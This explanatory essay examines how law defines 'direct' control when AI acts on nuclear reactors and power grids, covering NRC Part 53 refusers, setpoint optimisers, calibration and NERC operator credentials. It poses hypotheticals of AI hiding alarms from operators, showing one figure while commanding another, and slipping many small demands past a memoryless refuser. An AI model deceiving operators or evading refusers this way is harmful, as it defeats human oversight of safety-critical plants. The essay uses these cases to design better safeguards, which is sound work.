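Courts deciding who is responsible for harm have long had to determine when one person's act stops an outcome from counting as someone else's doing. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known answer in a book first published in 1959. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers 2018) draws two principles from it. People tend to pick out something abnormal as "the cause" of an event, such as the short circuit that started a fire rather than the oxygen the fire also needed. They also give special weight to a free and deliberate human act. If a second person makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to exploit a situation the first person created, the outcome normally counts as the second person's doing. Lawyers call this an intervening act and say that it breaks the chain of causation, although no physical break occurs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia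 of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out.

Applied to a reactor, an action would be direct unless another person's free, deliberate and informed decision came between the action and its effect.

Machines don't count as intervening deciders under this doctrine. A second entry titled *Causation in the Law*, on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, gives the example of a spring-gun rigged to shoot an intruder. The person who set it has killed directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. An ordinary controller is a mechanism in the same sense, so an AI that raises the setpoint acts as directly as one that moves the rod. Hart and Honoré's contrast between normal and abnormal conditions leads to the same result. A controller pursuing its target is a normal condition, like the oxygen in a room where a fire starts, so the cause is the abnormal condition, the new target.

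Advice is different. The legal scholar Glanville Williams wrote that urging someone to do something doesn't cause them to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) quotes him in explaining an earlier English case, under which a supplier of illegal drugs is never guilty of manslaughter if a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug and dies. By analogy, an operator who freely acts on an AI's recommendation to move the rod would be the one who moved it.

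Much then depends on what "informed" requires, and English judges disagree about that. Benjamin Field gave whisky to a man he wanted dead. The man drank it, not knowing what Field intended, and died from a combination of alcohol and a sedative. In 2021 the Court of Appeal held that Field's hidden intention had changed the nature of the act, so the decision to drink was not free and informed. In April 2026 a different panel disagreed. It found no evidence that the deception had led the man to drink, held the murder conviction unsafe, and agreed to certify the question for the Supreme Court. But it also said murder would have been a perfectly straightforward charge if Field had secretly given the man the sedative, intending him to drink on top of it and die.

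The case suggests a useful distinction for control rooms, though English criminal law has no authority over American reactors. An operator who doesn't know how an AI arrived at its recommendation may still make a fairly informed decision if they know what the button does and what state the plant is in. If the same AI also filters the alarms and has hidden the one that mattered, the operator is missing a fact about the danger itself. English law calls a person deceived in this way an "innocent agent" and treats them as part of the mechanism.

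The doctrine does not fit advisory systems perfectly. Hart and Honoré excluded people who act in concert from their rule, and an operator whose employer installed the AI to help with the job looks more like a partner than a stranger exploiting a situation. The doctrine can also make too many people controllers. A technician who miscalibrates a temperature sensor may cause the automatic controller to move the rods, with no human decision in between. Calibration would then be a direct act of control, even though instrument technicians are not licensed as reactor operators.

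Some scholars reject the whole approach. Jane Stapleton, whom Summers quotes, calls judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan" that hides policy decisions. Summers replies that psychology experiments support Hart and Honoré's two principles as descriptions of how people judge causes. Even if he is right, courts use those judgements to assign blame after the harm, whereas a licensing authority must decide beforehand who may act. Other critics want judges to ask openly who should bear the risk, which is much closer to what the NRC does.

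### An effect on the plant in real time

Bye's control loop covers functions that influence the plant "directly" and "in real time". Using "directly" to define directness would be circular, so the test has to rely on "in real time". An action would be direct if it belonged to a function that was influencing the plant as it ran, and indirect if it produced something for people to use later.

This rule captures a difference that the wiring diagram doesn't show. Maintenance engineers who use AI to predict when a pump will wear out usually have time to check the prediction, and they aren't responsible for monitoring the plant minute by minute. An operator dealing with a fault may have to act on the same prediction immediately. The boundary also affects how reliable the software must be. Bye says that 94 per cent accuracy may be good enough for some uses of AI, while nuclear process control requires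 failure rates of around one in a million.

Work done offline can still cause harm in the control loop. A maintenance crew might leave a backup pump's valve closed, and nobody would notice until the plant needed the pump months later. Risk analysts have long studied such latent failures, and Bye expects that AI used in design could introduce new ones. Bye asks whether offline systems have "hidden links" to the running plant, and concludes that there is probably no fixed answer to when an action is inside the loop.

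The larger problem for licensing is that Bye's boundary includes too much. People who operate pumps and valves in the plant influence it in real time, and many of them need no licence. The boundary would also include an AI that only filters alarms. Bye uses it to decide which systems need a particular kind of safety analysis, and it works well for that, but a system can need careful analysis without needing a licensed operator.

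### Designed function

An action could also be direct if it used equipment designed to control reactivity or power. Control rods and power setpoints serve that purpose. A feedwater pump is designed to supply water, although changing its speed can alter the reactor's power.

Designers write these purposes down before the plant starts, so a company would know in advance which actions needed a licence. Under this rule, putting the copying program between the AI and the rod drive makes no difference, because the rods still serve the same purpose. The rule also explains why nobody thinks of a door as a reactor control, even if leaving it open could chill a pipe and eventually affect the coolant.

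However, designers describe the purposes of their own products, so a supplier could call an AI a maintenance scheduler while giving it a tool that writes setpoints. Bye asks whether engineers can confine a system to "exactly that use that it was intended and designed for". Where they can't, its stated purpose is a poor guide to what it can do. Purposes also overlap. Engineers design a turbine's steam valves to regulate the turbine, but operators at many pressurised-water reactors move those valves to change the plant's electrical output, and with it the reactor's power.

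### No one able to refuse in time

Under the last candidate test, an action is direct if its effect arrives before anyone with authority to stop it could notice it, judge it and stop it. If an AI withdraws a control rod by three steps in three seconds, and an operator needs 20 seconds to see the movement and decide whether it is right, the AI has acted directly. If the AI must announce each movement and wait 60 seconds before making it, the operator has time to refuse, so the action is not direct.

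This test comes closest to the reason for wanting a person between the AI and the plant. It explains the worry about an operator who has only ten seconds to respond to a recommendation. It would also encourage designers to build in delays where the plant can tolerate them.

But the rule is too lenient towards slow machines. An AI could make every rod movement of a 12-hour shift without counting as acting directly, as long as it moved slowly and somebody was watching. Bye describes an AI that bypasses the control room but that operators may still interrupt, and doubts whether people can intervene effectively after long periods of only monitoring. If they can't, the same AI's actions might count as indirect at the start of a shift and direct by the end.

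The rule is also too strict about emergencies. Plants shut down automatically because people react too slowly. When the protection system drops the control rods, nobody has time to refuse the action, nor should anyone refuse it. A regulator who adopted this rule would need an exception for automatic shutdown.

### How the tests divide the three cases

The tests do not all give the same results for the three AIs from the opening example, each of which raised a reactor's power by 2 per cent.

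| Test | AI signals the rod drive | AI raises the setpoint | AI advises the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last physical link | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| No independent decision in between | Direct | Direct | Indirect, if the operator's decision is free and informed |
| Real-time effect | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Designed function | Direct | Direct | Indirect, because the AI only informs |
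| No one able to refuse in time | Direct if the rod moves too fast for anyone to stop it | Direct if the controller responds too fast for anyone to stop it | Indirect, unless the operator has too little time to judge |

A company that wanted to avoid licensing its AI's setpoint changes would favour the last-physical-link test, since most of the other tests treat the setpoint like the rod. The designed-function and independent-decision tests agree about these three cases but disagree about the technician who calibrates the temperature sensor. The independent-decision test counts calibration as direct if only machines follow it, but the designed-function test does not, because a sensor's purpose is to measure.

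### Three steps of a rod and a turn of a valve

All five tests concern how an action reaches the reactor, not how much it changes the reactor's power. In a pressurised-water reactor, a more direct action doesn't necessarily change power more. The numbers below are illustrative round figures, and real ones vary with the design, the age of the fuel and the amount of boron dissolved in the coolant.

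Suppose each step of rod withdrawal adds 10 pcm of reactivity. Each degree Celsius of warming in the coolant takes away 30 pcm, because warmer water slows neutrons less well. Each extra 1 per cent of power takes away another 15 pcm, because the fuel gets hotter and absorbs more neutrons without splitting. When the power is steady, reactivity is zero, so any changes must cancel out:

$$10\,r - 30\,\Delta T - 15\,\Delta P = 0$$

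Here *r* is the number of steps withdrawn, *ΔT* is the change in coolant temperature and *ΔP* is the change in power, in per cent. Once the plant has settled, the reactor must also produce exactly as much heat as the steam carries away. If it produced more, the coolant would keep warming. So *ΔP* must equal the change in steam demand.

An operator now withdraws the rods by three steps and leaves the turbine valve alone. This adds 30 pcm, and the power starts to rise. But the turbine is drawing no more steam than before, so the extra heat warms the coolant. Once the coolant is 1 °C warmer, the warming has cancelled the 30 pcm that the rods added. The power returns to its old level, and the coolant stays slightly warmer.

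Next, the operator starts again from the original state, leaves the rods alone and opens the turbine valve far enough to draw 2 per cent more heat. The coolant cools by 1 °C, which adds 30 pcm of reactivity, the same amount as the three steps of rod. The power rises, and the hotter fuel takes away 15 pcm for each per cent, so reactivity is back to zero when the power is 2 per cent higher. The power stays at that level for as long as the valve stays in its new position.

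| | Reactivity added | Coolant after settling | Power after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rods out three steps, same steam demand | 30 pcm | 1 °C warmer | Unchanged |
| Turbine valve opened, rods still | 30 pcm | 1 °C cooler | 2 per cent higher |

In Pearl's terms, moving the rods has a controlled direct effect on reactivity of 10 pcm per step, with temperature and power held fixed. The valve has no such effect, because it acts only through the coolant temperature. But the rods have no total effect on the settled power level, while the valve raises it by 2 per cent.

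Suppose the rods are on automatic control, with a fixed temperature to hold. When the operator opens the valve by the same amount, the controller withdraws the rods by three steps to keep the coolant temperature constant, since 10 × 3 − 15 × 2 = 0. In the records, the power would go up by 2 per cent whenever the rods came out three steps, so anyone reading them could easily conclude that the rods had raised the power. Moving the rods on their own, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense, would show that they hadn't.

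This simplified arithmetic leaves out the time the plant takes to settle and the effect of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and would shift the balance again over several hours. But the main result does not depend on the particular numbers. As long as the feedback from warmer coolant is strong enough, a reactor supplying a turbine ends up at the power the steam system draws.

This makes the legal distinction between controls and other apparatus awkward. The rod switch is a control, while the turbine valve usually counts as other apparatus, so an AI with access only to the valve could determine the reactor's power output hour after hour without touching a control. The valve would count as "directly" affecting the power level if coolant temperature were left out of the variable set, but it would then be hard to explain why other apparatus has a separate category.

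### What could still justify treating the rods differently

Licensing exists mainly to prevent accidents, so the level at which reactor power settles after a small change may be the wrong thing to measure. There are three better reasons to let only licensed operators move the control rods.

One test is how quickly the effect follows the action. The chain reaction starts to respond as soon as a control rod moves. When a turbine valve opens, the cooler water first has to travel from the steam generator to the core, which takes several seconds. That delay is short for a person, but it gives automatic equipment time to act.

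The size of the possible change matters more. With 200 steps of travel at 10 pcm each, a group of rods could add 2,000 pcm. In fresh uranium fuel, about 650 pcm is enough for the chain reaction to grow without the small share of neutrons that emerge seconds after a fission. Power then rises far too quickly for any operator to control. Designers limit how fast the drives can pull the rods, and the protection system should shut the reactor down long before this happens. A turbine valve can normally add much less, because the coolant's temperature stops falling once the reactor's power matches the demand for steam.

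The third reason is that rods can act when feedback is too weak to correct a mistake. The three-step withdrawal was harmless because the reactor was already hot and supplying a turbine. During start-up, the core may be producing so little heat that even a large proportional rise in power barely warms the fuel or the water. The same 30 pcm would then double the power every few minutes until there was enough heat for the feedback to take effect. The turbine isn't yet drawing steam, so its valve doesn't affect the power, and the rods control it in just the way the legal definition seems to assume.

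These are good reasons, but they concern speed, size and feedback, and directness is only a rough guide to those. On the steam side, a large valve that sticks open or a broken pipe can cool the water quickly enough to add a great deal of reactivity. Rods, meanwhile, can be made fairly safe. If engineers limited an AI to three steps of rod in total, using a separate device that it could not alter, the most it could add would be 30 pcm of reactivity. That AI would still be moving a control, whereas one with unrestricted access to the steam valves might not be, even though it could do more damage.

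## Software layers between an AI and the equipment

An AI at a nuclear plant is unlikely to be connected directly to the control rod drive. Its output will usually reach the equipment through another layer, such as an ordinary controller, a plant operator using a computer, or an agreement with the grid operator. Some of its output will take effect months later, as a new calibration or a revised procedure. Each of these layers can stop some mistakes but will let others through.

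### An optimiser that writes setpoints

Refineries have used optimisers for decades. These programs read the state of a plant, calculate which targets would save the most fuel or make the most product, and write them into the setpoint fields of ordinary controllers. An AI in this role only sends a number over the plant's network. The controller checks that the number is within the permitted range and may limit how quickly the target can change. It then moves the valve or control rods as if an operator had typed the number. Operators can stop the optimiser by switching the controller back to targets entered on their own screen, and the protection system acts if a measured value passes its limit.

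Range checks can miss dangerous combinations, because each controller checks only its own number. The water in a pressurised-water reactor must stay under enough pressure not to boil. Suppose the pressure controller accepts any target from 13 to 16 megapascals, and the temperature controller accepts any target that keeps the hottest coolant between 310 and 330 °C. (These ranges are illustrative, and wider than a real plant would allow.) At 15.5 megapascals water boils at about 345 °C, so coolant at 325 °C has a margin of 20 °C. If an AI requests 13 megapascals and 330 °C, both controllers accept the request. But water at that pressure boils at about 331 °C, which leaves a margin of only 1 °C. The protection system should shut the reactor down before the margin gets that small, because its designers foresaw this combination.

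There is a good case for treating the writing of a setpoint as control. Choosing targets is much of what an operator does at an automated plant. If writing a setpoint didn't count, anyone could run the reactor from the control-room screen without a licence, as long as they left the controllers in automatic. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021), a staff white paper that prepared the ground for Part 53, supports this view. It quotes an earlier staff summary of section 50.54, under which a change in reactor power is lawful only if a licensed operator makes it at the controls or authorises the use of other apparatus. On that reading, whether the change is lawful depends on who decided to make it, whichever device moves the rods.

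The counterargument is that machines already write setpoints. At many pressurised-water reactors, a simple program calculates the rod controller's target temperature from the turbine load, and nobody thinks the program needs a licence. But designers chose its formula, the NRC reviewed the design, and operators learn the formula in training, so an operator who raises the turbine load knows how the target will change. Operators would have no comparable formula to learn for an AI that weighs forty measurements before it picks a target.

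The range of settings that a controller between the AI and the equipment permits matters more than whether there is a controller. Suppose a licensed operator sets the power at 90 per cent. If the controller lets the AI adjust it by half a per cent either way, the operator has chosen the power and the AI is fine-tuning it. If the controller accepts anything from 60 to 100 per cent, the AI is choosing the power.

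In its replies to public comments on Part 53, the NRC (2026) considered a similar arrangement with a person in place of the AI. A commenter imagined unlicensed staff who would command a reactor's "states" or "modes" and leave the details to automation. The NRC replied that this might be permissible if those staff did not operate anything that met the definition of controls, and if a licensed operator monitored the plant during any action that might affect reactivity. It did not decide the harder question of whether the mode selector would itself be a control. The commenter had also argued that such staff would need less training because they would not have to use information about the reactor's state to make decisions, whereas an optimiser does use that information.

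### A recommendation and a click

An advisory system might display "reduce power to 95 per cent" beside a button marked Accept. At one plant, clicking the button only records that the operator has read the recommendation, and the operator then types the new target into the normal control screen. At another, the click sends the target to the controller.

The two systems look almost identical, but the NRC's design guidelines would classify them differently. The guidelines, which the NRC white paper reproduces, set out five levels of automation from manual to autonomous operation. Software that helps an operator assess a situation or plan a response is a support system. By connecting one button, a plant could turn a support system into "operation by consent", in which the automation performs the task itself once an operator directs it to, while the operator watches closely and may intervene.

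Both plants probably comply with the ban on unlicensed manipulation, since a licensed person clicks the button. One could still argue that the AI is in control, because the operator only approves or rejects a change whose timing, size and other details the AI has chosen. One click might also start a sequence of 40 valve movements lasting an hour. The operator would then be approving the fortieth movement without knowing what state the plant will be in when it happens.

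A language model adds a further problem, because the sentence on the operator's screen and the command to the controller can be separate pieces of text. The model might write "reduce power to 95 per cent" on the screen but put 59 in the command, and the operator would unknowingly approve a reduction to 59 per cent. Engineers can prevent this by using ordinary software to display the command itself, copied from the message that the operator's click will send.

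A person who follows advice can still be operating the equipment. Reactor operators work through written procedures step by step, especially in emergencies, and nobody says that the procedure's author is running the plant. Accepting an AI's recommendation is different because other people review a procedure before anyone uses it, usually with plenty of time, whereas the AI's recommendation may be seconds old and the operator is its only reviewer. According to the white paper, people's trust in automation depends mainly on how reliable they perceive it to be, so a long run of good recommendations can weaken the operator's review.

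The default also matters. If the AI goes ahead after 30 seconds unless the operator clicks Reject, an operator who is on the telephone approves the action by doing nothing. This is not useful consent. It is closer to what the guidelines call "operation by exception", in which the system is essentially autonomous unless particular circumstances arise. The licensed operator is mostly there to satisfy the regulation unless the screen shows the real command, the operator has the time and information to judge it, and the plant stays as it is until the operator clicks. Under those conditions, a click is good evidence that the operator made the decision.

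### Requests from the grid

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match from second to second, so some power plants must keep changing their output. *Load following capabilities of nuclear power plants* (2020), a factsheet from SNETP, a European nuclear research platform, describes several ways a reactor can do this. The reactor's output can vary automatically with the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply. The plant's operator can plan a daily profile, typically with less power at night. The organisation that runs the grid can also instruct the plant to change its output at short notice, which SNETP calls load following.

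The NRC uses "load following" more narrowly than SNETP does. A commenter on Part 53 suggested that the definition should cover a plant "manually or automatically" changing its output. The NRC declined, saying that the term applies only when the plant changes its load through "an automated intermediary system". It treats a manual change as a normal change of load that needs no extra rules. So if a dispatcher phones the control room and an operator reduces the power, the NRC does not count that as load following, although SNETP would.

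American plants have used the telephone method under the older rule. According to an International Atomic Energy Agency report quoted in the NRC white paper, the grid operator or a company planner calls the main control room and says what change is wanted and how fast. The plant's operators then make the change, or reject the request if it would put the unit at risk. NECG's *PJM Load Duration Curve (LDC)*, a consultancy's reply to the claim that nuclear plants cannot operate flexibly, names the Columbia Generating Station in Washington State, which has reduced its output at the request of the federal agency that sells its electricity. This usually happens in spring, when melting snow gives the region's dams more power than the region needs.

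These changes have been slow and fairly rare. The NRC's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Input to DOE Request for Information/RFI*, a 2010 response to a Department of Energy inquiry, stated that US plants were designed to run at a steady output, not to load follow, whether through operators or an external signal. Operators could generally adjust power, but rapid changes were difficult, and changes near the end of a fuel cycle were the hardest.

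The older rule does not allow the grid to change a reactor's output without the reactor's operators. In the simplest form of this practice, a signal from the grid control centre would open the turbine valves, and the reactor's power would rise in response without anyone moving a control rod. The white paper concludes that paragraphs (i) to (l) of section 50.54 still preclude this in the United States. In France, the grid operator's actions can directly change a reactor's power.

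This conclusion matters for the AI that adjusts the feedwater 1,440 times in a shift. If an operator could satisfy the consent rule by approving all of those adjustments in advance, an operator could also approve a shift's worth of grid signals in advance, and direct control by the grid would already be lawful. NRC staff thought it was not. Their white paper does not mention advance consent by name and is not a binding interpretation, but it suggests that a general approval before the adjustments begin isn't enough.

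### The refusal test in Part 53

Some developers want to sell microreactors as the main source of power for remote communities and bases. According to the white paper, such a reactor would benefit from letting demand set its output without an operator's intervention. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It allows reactors to run this way only if something or someone is "immediately capable of refusing demands" that could challenge the plant's safe operation or that the condition of its equipment rules out.

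Section 53.740(f), in the eCFR text, lists three acceptable refusers, and a plant needs only one of them.

| Refuser | How it refuses | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic protection system with tighter limits than the safety analysis relies on | Acts when a measured value passes a limit | The demand itself, until the plant has begun to respond |
| Automated control system | Can compare the demand with programmed limits before acting on it | Anything its designers left out of the limits |
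| Licensed operator, senior operator or GLRO | Judges the demand from knowledge of the plant | Demands that arrive faster than anyone can read them |

For the protection system, "tighter" is measured against the plant's safety analysis. If the analysis relies on a shutdown at 109 per cent power, a system that acts at 104 per cent would be tighter.

Section 53.740(f)(2) lifts the duty in paragraph (e) to have a licensed individual monitor the plant if something between the grid's signal and the reactor can reject the signal. The number of devices in between does not matter, nor does whether the signal reaches the rods or only the turbine.

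Section 57.399(d) of the microreactor rule that the NRC proposed in May 2026 follows the same pattern. An executive order requires the NRC to issue the final rule by 23 November 2026.

Letting a machine refuse requests follows from how NRC staff described the problem. The 2021 white paper stated that a nuclear plant must be able to refuse requests that would "violate technical specifications or result in unsafe conditions". Technical specifications are the operating limits in a plant's licence. Machines are good at checking demands against written limits, and protection systems have shut reactors down automatically for decades. Speed is another reason to use a machine. If the grid sends a new signal every four seconds, a 12-hour shift brings 10,800 of them, and a person who had to consider each one would either hold up the system or stop considering them.

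The program that turns down unreasonable requests for electricity is also not the last defence, because a protection system with tighter limits acts before the ordinary limits, which remain in place behind it. Its job is easier than that of a program that replaces the operator as a safeguard. This may explain why the NRC was stricter about software elsewhere in Part 53. A commenter wanted to add "digital software/controls" to the safeguards that let a plant qualify for the less demanding GLRO regime. The NRC replied that the regime called for highly robust protection against human error, such as inherent features of the design, and that the addition would not meet that purpose. However, its position is not entirely consistent, since in another reply it left applicants free to use automation to meet the criteria for the same regime.

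Whether the dispatcher controls the reactor under this arrangement depends partly on what "control" means. The dispatcher determines the reactor's power hour by hour, but does so by asking for electricity. The dispatcher knows nothing about the coolant or the fuel, and the plant decides how to respond. The white paper distinguishes this from remote operation, in which a licensed operator at another site manipulates and supervises the reactor. Section 53.740(f) also keeps the ban on unlicensed manipulation. A company could not rely on the section to let an outside AI choose rod positions, because it covers load following, which is a change in the plant's output in response to a demand.

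### Many small demands

Requests for power may increasingly come from data centres. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, an order of 16 July 2026, directed the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to write standards for connecting large computing loads to the grid. If a data centre had a reactor next door, an AI that schedules the centre's computing jobs could request more power from the reactor before each large job.

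Suppose that fuel at this plant can crack if power rises too quickly, so the plant may not increase power by more than 3 percentage points in any hour. The refuser rejects any single demand for more than 1 point. If the AI asks for another 0.2 points every minute, the refuser allows each demand, and after an hour the power has risen by 12 points, four times the limit.

The refuser needs a memory. If *P(t)* is the power now, *d* is the new demand and time is in minutes, it should accept the demand only if

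$$P(t) + d - P(t-60) \le 3$$

Starting from steady power, the first 15 demands total exactly 3 points and pass. The refuser rejects the sixteenth, although it is the same size as the others.

The wording of section 53.740(f) can cover a series of small increases. The refuser must be able to reject demands "when they could challenge" safe operation, and after 15 increases in 15 minutes, a sixteenth could do so, however small. But the regulation doesn't explicitly require a refuser to keep a history of demands, so a company might install one that checks each demand alone and believe it has complied. An inspector would have to test the refuser with sequences of demands as well as single large ones.

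A limit on the hourly rise would still miss other patterns. The AI could alternate between asking for 1 point more and 1 point less all day. The power would stay within a narrow range, but the metal would expand and contract hundreds of times, and designers allow for only a limited number of these cycles over a plant's life. The NRC also told the Department of Energy that power changes are most troublesome near the end of a fuel cycle, so a refuser with limits set for fresh fuel may be too permissive a year later. A licensed operator might notice either problem, but paragraph (e) does not require anyone to watch the plant during load following.

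### One AI that asks and answers

Suppose the technology company that owns the data centre also supplies the reactor's control software. A single AI predicts how much power the data centre needs, sends the demand to the plant, and decides whether the plant can safely meet it.

Read literally, Section 53.740(f) permits this. It allows "an automated control system" to refuse a demand and does not require that system to be independent of whatever makes the demand. An early NRC draft of Part 53 defined automation as a device or system that "accomplishes (partially or fully) a function or task", which would certainly include an AI.

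Having the same AI make requests and refuse the dangerous ones loses most of the protection that a separate refuser would provide. If one in 1,000 of the AI's requests is dangerous, and a separate refuser misses one in 1,000 of those, a dangerous request gets through once in a million requests, provided the two systems' mistakes are unrelated. But if one AI does both jobs and misjudges the coolant temperature, it will request too much power and then approve the request because of the same mistake. The failure rate could then be close to one in 1,000, about the same as with no refuser.

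A regulator could resist the literal reading in two ways. It could hold that such a system isn't "capable of refusing", because the system cannot reject a demand for a reason it failed to see when it made the demand. It could also argue that load following is a response to instructions or signals from outside the plant. If the plant's own control AI decides how much power to produce, it isn't load following, and the duty to monitor under paragraph (e) applies again. A company could answer that the data centre's computing jobs are outside the plant, whichever program translates them into megawatts. It would be simpler for the NRC to state in guidance that the system that can refuse demands must have its own sensors and software, and that the source of the demands must not be able to change that system's limits.

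Licensed operators would still have some power over this plant, because the NRC revised Part 53 in response to a comment to require that every plant let them shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are stationed. That ability is valuable, but an operator needs a reason to use it, and the AI in this example may also be the system that reports that everything is normal.

### Changes that take effect later

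An AI can change a reactor's power without sending it a command. Plants regularly calibrate their reactor power meters against a heat balance, which calculates the power from the flow and temperature of the water. Suppose an AI gets this calculation wrong, and a technician enters a correction that makes the meters read 2 per cent low. When the display shows 100 per cent, the true power is 100 ÷ 0.98, or about 102 per cent. The operators and automatic controllers will hold it there, and every screen will look normal. A shutdown set for 109 per cent on the same meters would now happen at a true power of about 111 per cent.

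Alarm limits affect the plant by determining when the operator is warned. If a tank is losing 1 percentage point of its level every minute and its pump will stop at 40 per cent, an alarm at 50 per cent gives the operator ten minutes to act. If an AI lowers the limit to 42 per cent to reduce nuisance alarms, the operator has two minutes. A mistake in a procedure can have no effect for years, until somebody needs that page. Even a tiny change to control code can matter. If a programmer doubles the first constant in the PID controller from the opening example, the same error of 5 opens the valve by 20 percentage points instead of 10.

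The main protection is the delay before a change takes effect. An engineer can spend a week checking a calibration method or testing new code on a simulator, far longer than an operator ever has to consider a setpoint. But once the change is in place, it applies every time the software runs, and there may be no later chance for anyone to refuse it. The licensed operator on shift may not know about the change.

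Nuclear regulation deals with such changes mostly by controlling modifications to the plant. Under Part 53, a company evaluates whether a change to the plant's documented safety case needs a licence amendment approved by the NRC. The NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (June 2026) describes an approach that the agency's staff will accept. This process suits a new control program better than a calibration constant or an alarm limit, because the safety case may not include the number, and the change then depends on the company's own maintenance procedures.

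Two commenters on Part 53 wanted clearer lines of authority. One asked for a requirement to identify who in the organisation may make configuration changes, and the other for a shift manager who must have "explicit knowledge" of any on-shift activity involving the plant. The NRC adopted neither suggestion, and called the requirement for a single person in charge of the shift overly restrictive. It did keep a requirement to correct faults in training simulators promptly, since operators trained on a faulty simulator may respond wrongly when the plant behaves differently. The same problem would arise if an AI changed the control code and nobody updated the simulator.

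Changes to calibration, software or procedures can have much the same effect as operating the controls. Making the meters read 2 per cent low affects the reactor in nearly the same way as raising its power setpoint by 2 per cent, and is worse in one respect, because nobody can see the change on the screen. But if every such change counted as manipulating the controls, instrument technicians, programmers and procedure writers would all need reactor operators' licences. The operator's examination tests whether someone can run a reactor, which is little help in finding a mistake in a calibration program. An independent check before the change takes effect is a better safeguard than a licence for the person who makes it.

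That argument holds only if someone has time to check the new values before the plant uses them. An AI could recalibrate the power meters every hour, or tune a controller's constants continuously, without any such check. The company might still classify this as maintenance. But an AI that can shift the meters by 2 per cent every hour can change the reactor's true power just as effectively as one that writes the setpoint, even while the setpoint stays at 100.

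## How power grids, pipelines, water systems and aviation define control

Manipulating a reactor's controls requires a licence, so an AI that recalibrates the power meters can change the reactor's output without doing anything that plainly needs a licensed person. Regulators of other infrastructure require credentials for different acts. On the power grid, people need a credential to give commands, and on a pipeline they need one to have authority over what the control room does. People at drinking-water plants need a certificate to make certain decisions. In aviation, authority over the flight matters most, even when an autopilot is flying.

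### Power grids: giving the command

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the grid's standards body, defines a system operator in its glossary as an individual at a control centre who "operates or directs the operation of" the high-voltage grid in real time. The control centre must belong to a balancing authority, which matches supply and demand in its area; a transmission operator, which runs the lines; or a reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region and can give orders to the other two.

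System operators can open some circuit breakers from a screen, but much of their job is telling other people what to do. NERC calls such an order an Operating Instruction and defines it as a "command" by operating personnel to "change or preserve the state, status, output, or input" of some part of the grid. Discussing general information or possible options doesn't count, so "Cut your output by 200 megawatts" is an Operating Instruction, but "we could cut your output or the plant's across the river" is not. An order to keep equipment in its current state also counts, whereas leaving a reactor's controls alone does not count as manipulating them.

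A standard in a NERC petition requires a power plant or transmission company to tell the reliability coordinator if it can't carry out the coordinator's instruction.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard (PER-003-2) requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to staff their real-time operating positions with certified system operators. Reliability coordinators may use only people with the Reliability Operator certificate, which covers eight areas of competency, from emergency preparedness to voltage control. The other two may also use people with narrower certificates, which cover five areas for transmission operators and four for balancing authorities. As evidence of compliance, organisations provide lists of positions, certificate numbers and work schedules. NERC grades any failure to staff a position properly as severe.

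Uncertified people may operate the grid under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the work. This is far more relaxed than the reactor rules, which require a special exemption even for a trainee to move a control rod under supervision. The grid rules are stricter in one respect, however. Several companies asked for an exception that would let uncertified staff run the grid during an emergency move to a backup control centre. The drafting team refused because companies might use the exception when it wasn't justified, according to NERC (2010).

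Suppose a storm knocks out one line, leaving a neighbouring line carrying 1,100 megawatts when it can safely carry only 1,000. An AI at the transmission operator's control centre calculates that 40 per cent of a nearby wind farm's output flows along the overloaded line, so cutting the wind farm's output by 250 megawatts would take 100 megawatts off the line. If the AI shows the certified operator this option and two alternatives, it has discussed options. The operator gives the command by phoning the wind farm and telling it to cut its output.

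But suppose the AI calls the wind farm itself, in a synthetic voice. A person who made that call would need a certificate. The AI is not "operating personnel", so on a literal reading it hasn't issued an Operating Instruction. The wind farm could then argue that it had no duty to obey, and the line might stay overloaded while the farm's staff looked for somebody to ask. It would make more sense to treat the AI as a way for the certified operator to give commands, as telephones and computer links already are. The operator would then be responsible for commands they may not have heard. The company would need to settle this with the wind farm before the storm.

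### Automatic generation control

Computers have sent commands to power plants for decades. A balancing authority has to keep its exports on schedule and help hold the grid's frequency at 60 hertz. It measures how far it has strayed with a number called the area control error (ACE). Leaving out a small correction for faulty meters, the formula is

$$ACE = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

Here *NI* is the area's net exports in megawatts and *F* is the frequency in hertz. The subscripts *A* and *S* mean actual and scheduled. *B* is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that expresses how much the area should help correct a frequency error.

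Suppose an area should be exporting 500 megawatts but is exporting only 460. The frequency is 59.98 hertz and *B* is −100. The missing exports contribute −40. The low frequency contributes −10 × (−100) × (−0.02), which is −20. The area control error is therefore −60, so the area is producing 60 megawatts too little. Automatic generation control, the software that corrects the error, might signal one plant to add 30 megawatts, a second to add 20 and a third to add 10. A few seconds later it measures again and sends new signals.

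A certified operator watches the system, can switch it off, and dispatches plants by hand if it fails, but does not approve these signals individually. Grid companies are comfortable with this because operators know the formula and the limits on each plant, and can compare the result with the frequency on their screens. A slightly wrong signal also does little damage before the next one corrects it.

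NERC's definition of a system operator does not depend on how the software calculates its signals. If a balancing authority replaced the rule for dividing the 60 megawatts among plants with an AI, the same people would need the same certificates, though they would be less able to predict which plant's output was about to change.

PER-003-2 has a more serious gap, because it applies to the positions in a control centre that perform certain tasks. If an AI took over every task of one position and the company abolished that position, there would be no position left to staff. The standard's requirements do not list the tasks that a company must leave to a person. NERC could fairly reply that somebody must still be responsible for the abolished position's tasks, since the purpose of the standard is to have certified people in control of the grid.

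### AI in grid control rooms

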